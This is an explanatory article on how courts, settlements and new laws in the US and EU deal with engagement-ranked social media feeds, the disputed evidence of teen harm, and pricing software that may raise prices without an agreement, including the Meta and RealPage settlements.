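In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* with Meta (2026), state attorneys general allege that the company set out to "ensnare" young people and misled the public about the dangers. According to the same document, Meta disputed the claims and maintained that its actions were always reasonable and lawful. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that the company's design was defective.

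These are the main terms for users under 18:

| Term | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit, which only a parent can lift | Time spent with the feed |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift | When they can see the feed |
| No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school, by default | How often the app calls them back |
| No numbers of likes or reactions | What they see beside each post |
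| Optional non-personalised feed | The ranking, for those who choose it |
| Meta must maintain, review and improve its content safety measures | Possibly the filters applied to posts |

If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

These terms leave the personalised feed's objective unchanged. Most limit teenagers' exposure to the feed. Better safety filters would add constraints to the specification, but the formula could still reward engagement with the posts that remain.

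Time limits can still greatly reduce exposure for the heaviest users. In New Mexico, the top 1% of teenagers by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day. A two-hour daily limit would cut 290 minutes by 59%. But a teenager who uses the apps for 90 minutes a day would lose no time and see the same ranking as before.

A time limit may also weaken the incentive to show content that is hard to put down. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, such content benefits the company because it lengthens sessions, and it can't lengthen a session that the app is about to end. But the company could try to get more replies or show more advertisements in each minute, and it still gains when lighter users spend more time on the app, up to the limit.

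The non-personalised feed is the only term that removes engagement ranking. Teenagers have to choose it, although EPIC says parents can make it the default. Few people usually change such settings, as Meta found when it made hiding like counts optional. A chronological feed also has problems. For example, in the 2020 election experiment it showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, but the auditor could establish whether the night block works without asking what the feed is rewarded for during the day. Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted.

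### Is ranking a design or an editorial choice?

Critics say these cases treat editorial choices as product defects. A newspaper editor can put a murder on the front page to sell copies, and nobody can sue on the grounds that a less sensational front page was a reasonable alternative design. They argue that courts would influence which speech people see if they awarded damages for how a feed ranks content.

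The US Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it said that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression. But it expressly left aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' online behaviour. A formula that adds up predicted likes and replies is close to such an algorithm. Most platforms also apply their own rules about what to remove or demote, which look more like an editor's decisions.

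The two legal defences are also awkward to combine, because Section 230 protects a platform from liability for other people's speech, while the First Amendment defence depends on the ranking being the platform's own speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in the case of a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video. It held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect the company from certain claims.

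Plaintiffs have mostly tried to avoid suing platforms as publishers. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) says that the state deliberately sued Meta over how it designed and maintained its products, rather than as a publisher. Judge Biedscheid relied on an earlier case about Snapchat's speed filter, in which a court held that Section 230 did not protect the company from the predictable consequences of a feature and reward system that encouraged dangerous behaviour.

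One way to separate harm caused by design from harm caused by content is to ask whether the harm would remain if every post were harmless. A notification at 2 a.m. can wake a child whatever it links to. A ranking formula usually does harm by choosing some posts over others, so a claim against it is harder to separate from a claim about content. This helps explain why the New Mexico order and the Meta settlement deal with hours, notifications and like counts.

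Judges disagree about whether algorithmic feeds are protected speech. PPC Land reports that on 5 August 2026, the day before Biedscheid's ruling, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not. If higher courts agree with the California judge, one of Biedscheid's reasons for leaving the ranking alone would no longer hold.

### The disputed evidence of harm

Critics also doubt that social media causes the harm. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder. Three of Meta's experts testified in New Mexico that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Both sides accepted that genes, family, neighbourhood and many other factors affect a teenager's mental health.

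Biedscheid thought Meta's experts had looked at the evidence too narrowly. He relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. Among those with any concern, the share was 21%.

These figures depend on separating cause from correlation. Students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, but depression may also lead teenagers to use their phones more. Ward drew on published research and adjusted for other influences the survey recorded, but could not rule out those it didn't. A civil court can still find for a plaintiff on this kind of evidence, because it generally asks what is more likely than not, a lower standard than scientists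 use to call a question settled.

Even if Ward is right, his estimates only compare children's health with what it would be without any social media. They don't separate the harm from Meta from the harm from YouTube or TikTok, which American teenagers use more. They also don't compare engagement ranking with another ranking, so they can't show how much of the harm a different objective would prevent. The judge reduced Meta's payment to reflect its market share, which accounts for the other platforms but not for the missing comparison between rankings.

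When adults stopped using Facebook or Instagram in experiments, their well-being improved only slightly on average, by no more than about 0.09 standard deviations. Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* argues that averages like these mislead, because a small share of users accounts for much of the activity. If one person in ten received the whole benefit, an average improvement of 0.09 would mean a very large improvement of 0.9 for each of them. The experiments don't show that the benefit is this concentrated, but some of Meta's own research suggests that a minority is affected. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used it at hours likely to displace sleep.

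### High prices without an agreement

Shoppers who pay too much because of pricing software suffer a financial loss, and product liability law generally covers injury to people and property. They have to turn to competition law, which mostly requires an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and European law similarly requires an agreement or concerted practice. Sellers who watch one another and separately decide to keep prices high do not break these rules.

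The law leaves such sellers alone partly because courts can't easily tell them what to do instead. A petrol station owner can't avoid seeing the price across the road, and a judge can't sensibly order the owner to ignore it. An agreement is easier to prohibit, and emails or meetings can prove it existed.

When two pricing programs learn separately to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues believe theirs did, they leave no emails as evidence of collusion, and their owners could have bought them in good faith. There may be nobody to prosecute, even if the programs raise prices as much as a cartel would and customers suffer the same loss.

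The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 to outlaw certain kinds of pricing program instead of looking for communication between sellers. Investigators can't replay a manager's decisions, but they can feed a program different prices and record its response, as researchers did with the forced price cut. Deciding which responses to ban is difficult because the simulated programs also cut their prices after a rival raised its own, and quickly matching a rival's discount is ordinary competition.

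Some existing rules don't require an agreement between companies. The US Federal Trade Commission can challenge an "unfair method of competition" by a single company, as it does in its case over Amazon's Project Nessie. It can point to a plan and a product there, but it would have a harder case against a shop whose program learned to keep prices high without anyone intending it.

### RealPage and the new state laws

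The case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, involved something closer to an agreement. The US Department of Justice sued the company in 2024, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential data about their rents, which the software used to set prices for all of them. A common supplier can coordinate its customers in this way even if they never speak to one another.

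RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The proposed judgment restricts its software in several ways:

- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not use the data to estimate effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing landlords.

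The first three terms restrict what the software can learn from, and the last changes how it turns predictions into rents. None of them stops the software from maximising a landlord's revenue. A program could still learn from its own records and publicly advertised rents that undercutting the building next door starts a price war.

California and New York passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's law covers any industry and applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using such a program as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into adopting the program's prices. The law also makes conspiracy cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege at the outset facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the sellers acted independently.

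New York's law applies only to housing but is broader there. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that collects data from several owners and recommends prices to them.

Neither law directly addresses programs that learn separately. If two petrol stations each build their own software, they have no common algorithm. If both buy the same program, California's law might cover it, but someone would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

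### What European law adds

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a company's own servers, and it covers products that people get for free. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Psychological injury counts if it is medically recognised.

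A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release, so a company can't defend itself simply by saying that a recommender learned its harmful behaviour later.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to get evidence and prove a defect. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose documents. For a ranking formula, those documents could include the experiments that American plaintiffs need to show a reasonable alternative. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court can presume one, though the company can try to disprove it.

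The directive does not treat information as a product, so the argument about content would probably come up again. Someone injured by a feed would have to blame the software rather than the posts. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, so it won't help people who overpay for petrol or rent.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies even if no injured person sues. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates, including risks to children and to mental well-being. The possible measures it lists include changes to recommender systems. These platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling users, an option similar to the one in the Meta settlement.

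On 10 July 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram break this law through addictive design. According to PPC Land, the Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender systems, and could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Unlike the New Mexico court, the Commission has a law that expressly covers recommender design, so it could press Meta to change what its feeds reward. It could also accept time limits and an optional feed, as the American states did.
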